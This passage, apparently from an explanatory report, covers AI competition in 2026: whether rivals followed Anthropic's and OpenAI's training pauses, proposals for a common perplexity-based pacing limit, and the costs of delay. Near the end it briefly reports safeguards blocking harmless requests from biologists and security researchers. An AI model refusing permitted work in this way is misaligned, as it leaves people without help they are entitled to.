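In the model, a bigger lead allows more safety, which supports one part of Decker's argument. Some people go further and want careful companies to build the biggest lead they can, then use it for safety work. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, attributes this plan to the blogger Scott Alexander and objects that it amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, because in both cases people who think they are the good guys speed up AI development.

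In the model, the leader can use its lead only to improve safety. A real company could also use it to increase profits or extend the lead, and extending it brings dangerous capabilities closer. The model also covers only one race with one winner, whereas real companies release several AI models a year and have to deal with customers, courts and their own staff.

### How competitors responded in 2026

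Competitors did follow the lead on some less demanding practices. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities, and Google released Gemini 4 in stages. They might have done this anyway, because helping criminals break into computers would get a company into trouble.

It is harder to tell whether anyone copied the costly delays. OpenAI paused training first, which Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic's summer pause became public two weeks later, but Anthropic linked it to incidents with its own models.

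On 30 November, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models in September to do safety work, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The disclosure gives much firmer support to scattered reports of a second pause. The timing fits Amodei's September call for slower progress, but OpenAI also had its own safety problems, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's example had any effect.

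OpenAI made the disclosure on the day Anthropic announced its pretraining delay. It also proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved, but it apparently did not announce a new delay. Five days later, it was too early to say whether any competitor would match Anthropic's six-week delay.

Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have followed with safety delays of their own. Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, according to Karpf, but his company xAI released a new model the same month.

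OpenAI's slowdown did not clearly allow any competitor to overtake it. In mid-September, Karpf described Anthropic as winning the AI race, helped by two profitable quarters in a row. But at least part of that success must have come before OpenAI's summer pause, and OpenAI kept releasing flagship models at about its usual rate.

Some companies slowed down, even though the race model might suggest that any delay was too risky for companies this close together. Perhaps they feared regulators, resignations or another embarrassing incident. But they chose delays short enough to keep their place in the race, so these cases provide little evidence about what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

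In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a way to test, with limited downside, whether other companies would follow a pause. One company would stop its capability research and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume if the pause did not cause others to stop. It would be difficult to decide what counts as following, since companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. For example, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI's statement on 30 November should be enough to keep Anthropic waiting.

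A common limit would avoid some of the disadvantages of delay, because no company would fall behind rivals that stopped at the same point. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing such a limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go past the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think limiting pre-training perplexity would help, but less than other ways of pacing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Companies could manipulate the measure, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture progress made after pre-training.

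Companies may find it difficult to agree on any common rule. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, which predicted that the company would soon get a "reality check".

### The known costs

OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it has not published a figure for the effect of that pause or its summer ones. Anthropic's six-week delay reduces a narrow lead. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, but says that at other times it doesn't.

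*OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 because of AI safety concerns, and suggests this might give Anthropic more room for its own stock market debut. Anthropic went public in November. Putting off a share sale can make it harder to pay for chips and data centres, although OpenAI can still raise money privately.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day it announced its pretraining delay, so the delay had no obvious cost on the stock market.

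Safeguards also inconvenience users by blocking harmless requests from people such as biologists and security researchers. Some of these problems shrink as staff improve the safeguards. OpenAI made the first controls on its long-running model deliberately strict and has since been adjusting them to interrupt less work.

The greatest harm from delay could be that benefits arrive too late for some people. Amodei, who thinks AI could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about what AI can do for medicine, a long pause could lead to many such deaths. A six-week delay to one training run would lead to far fewer, especially if it slows overall progress by only a few days.
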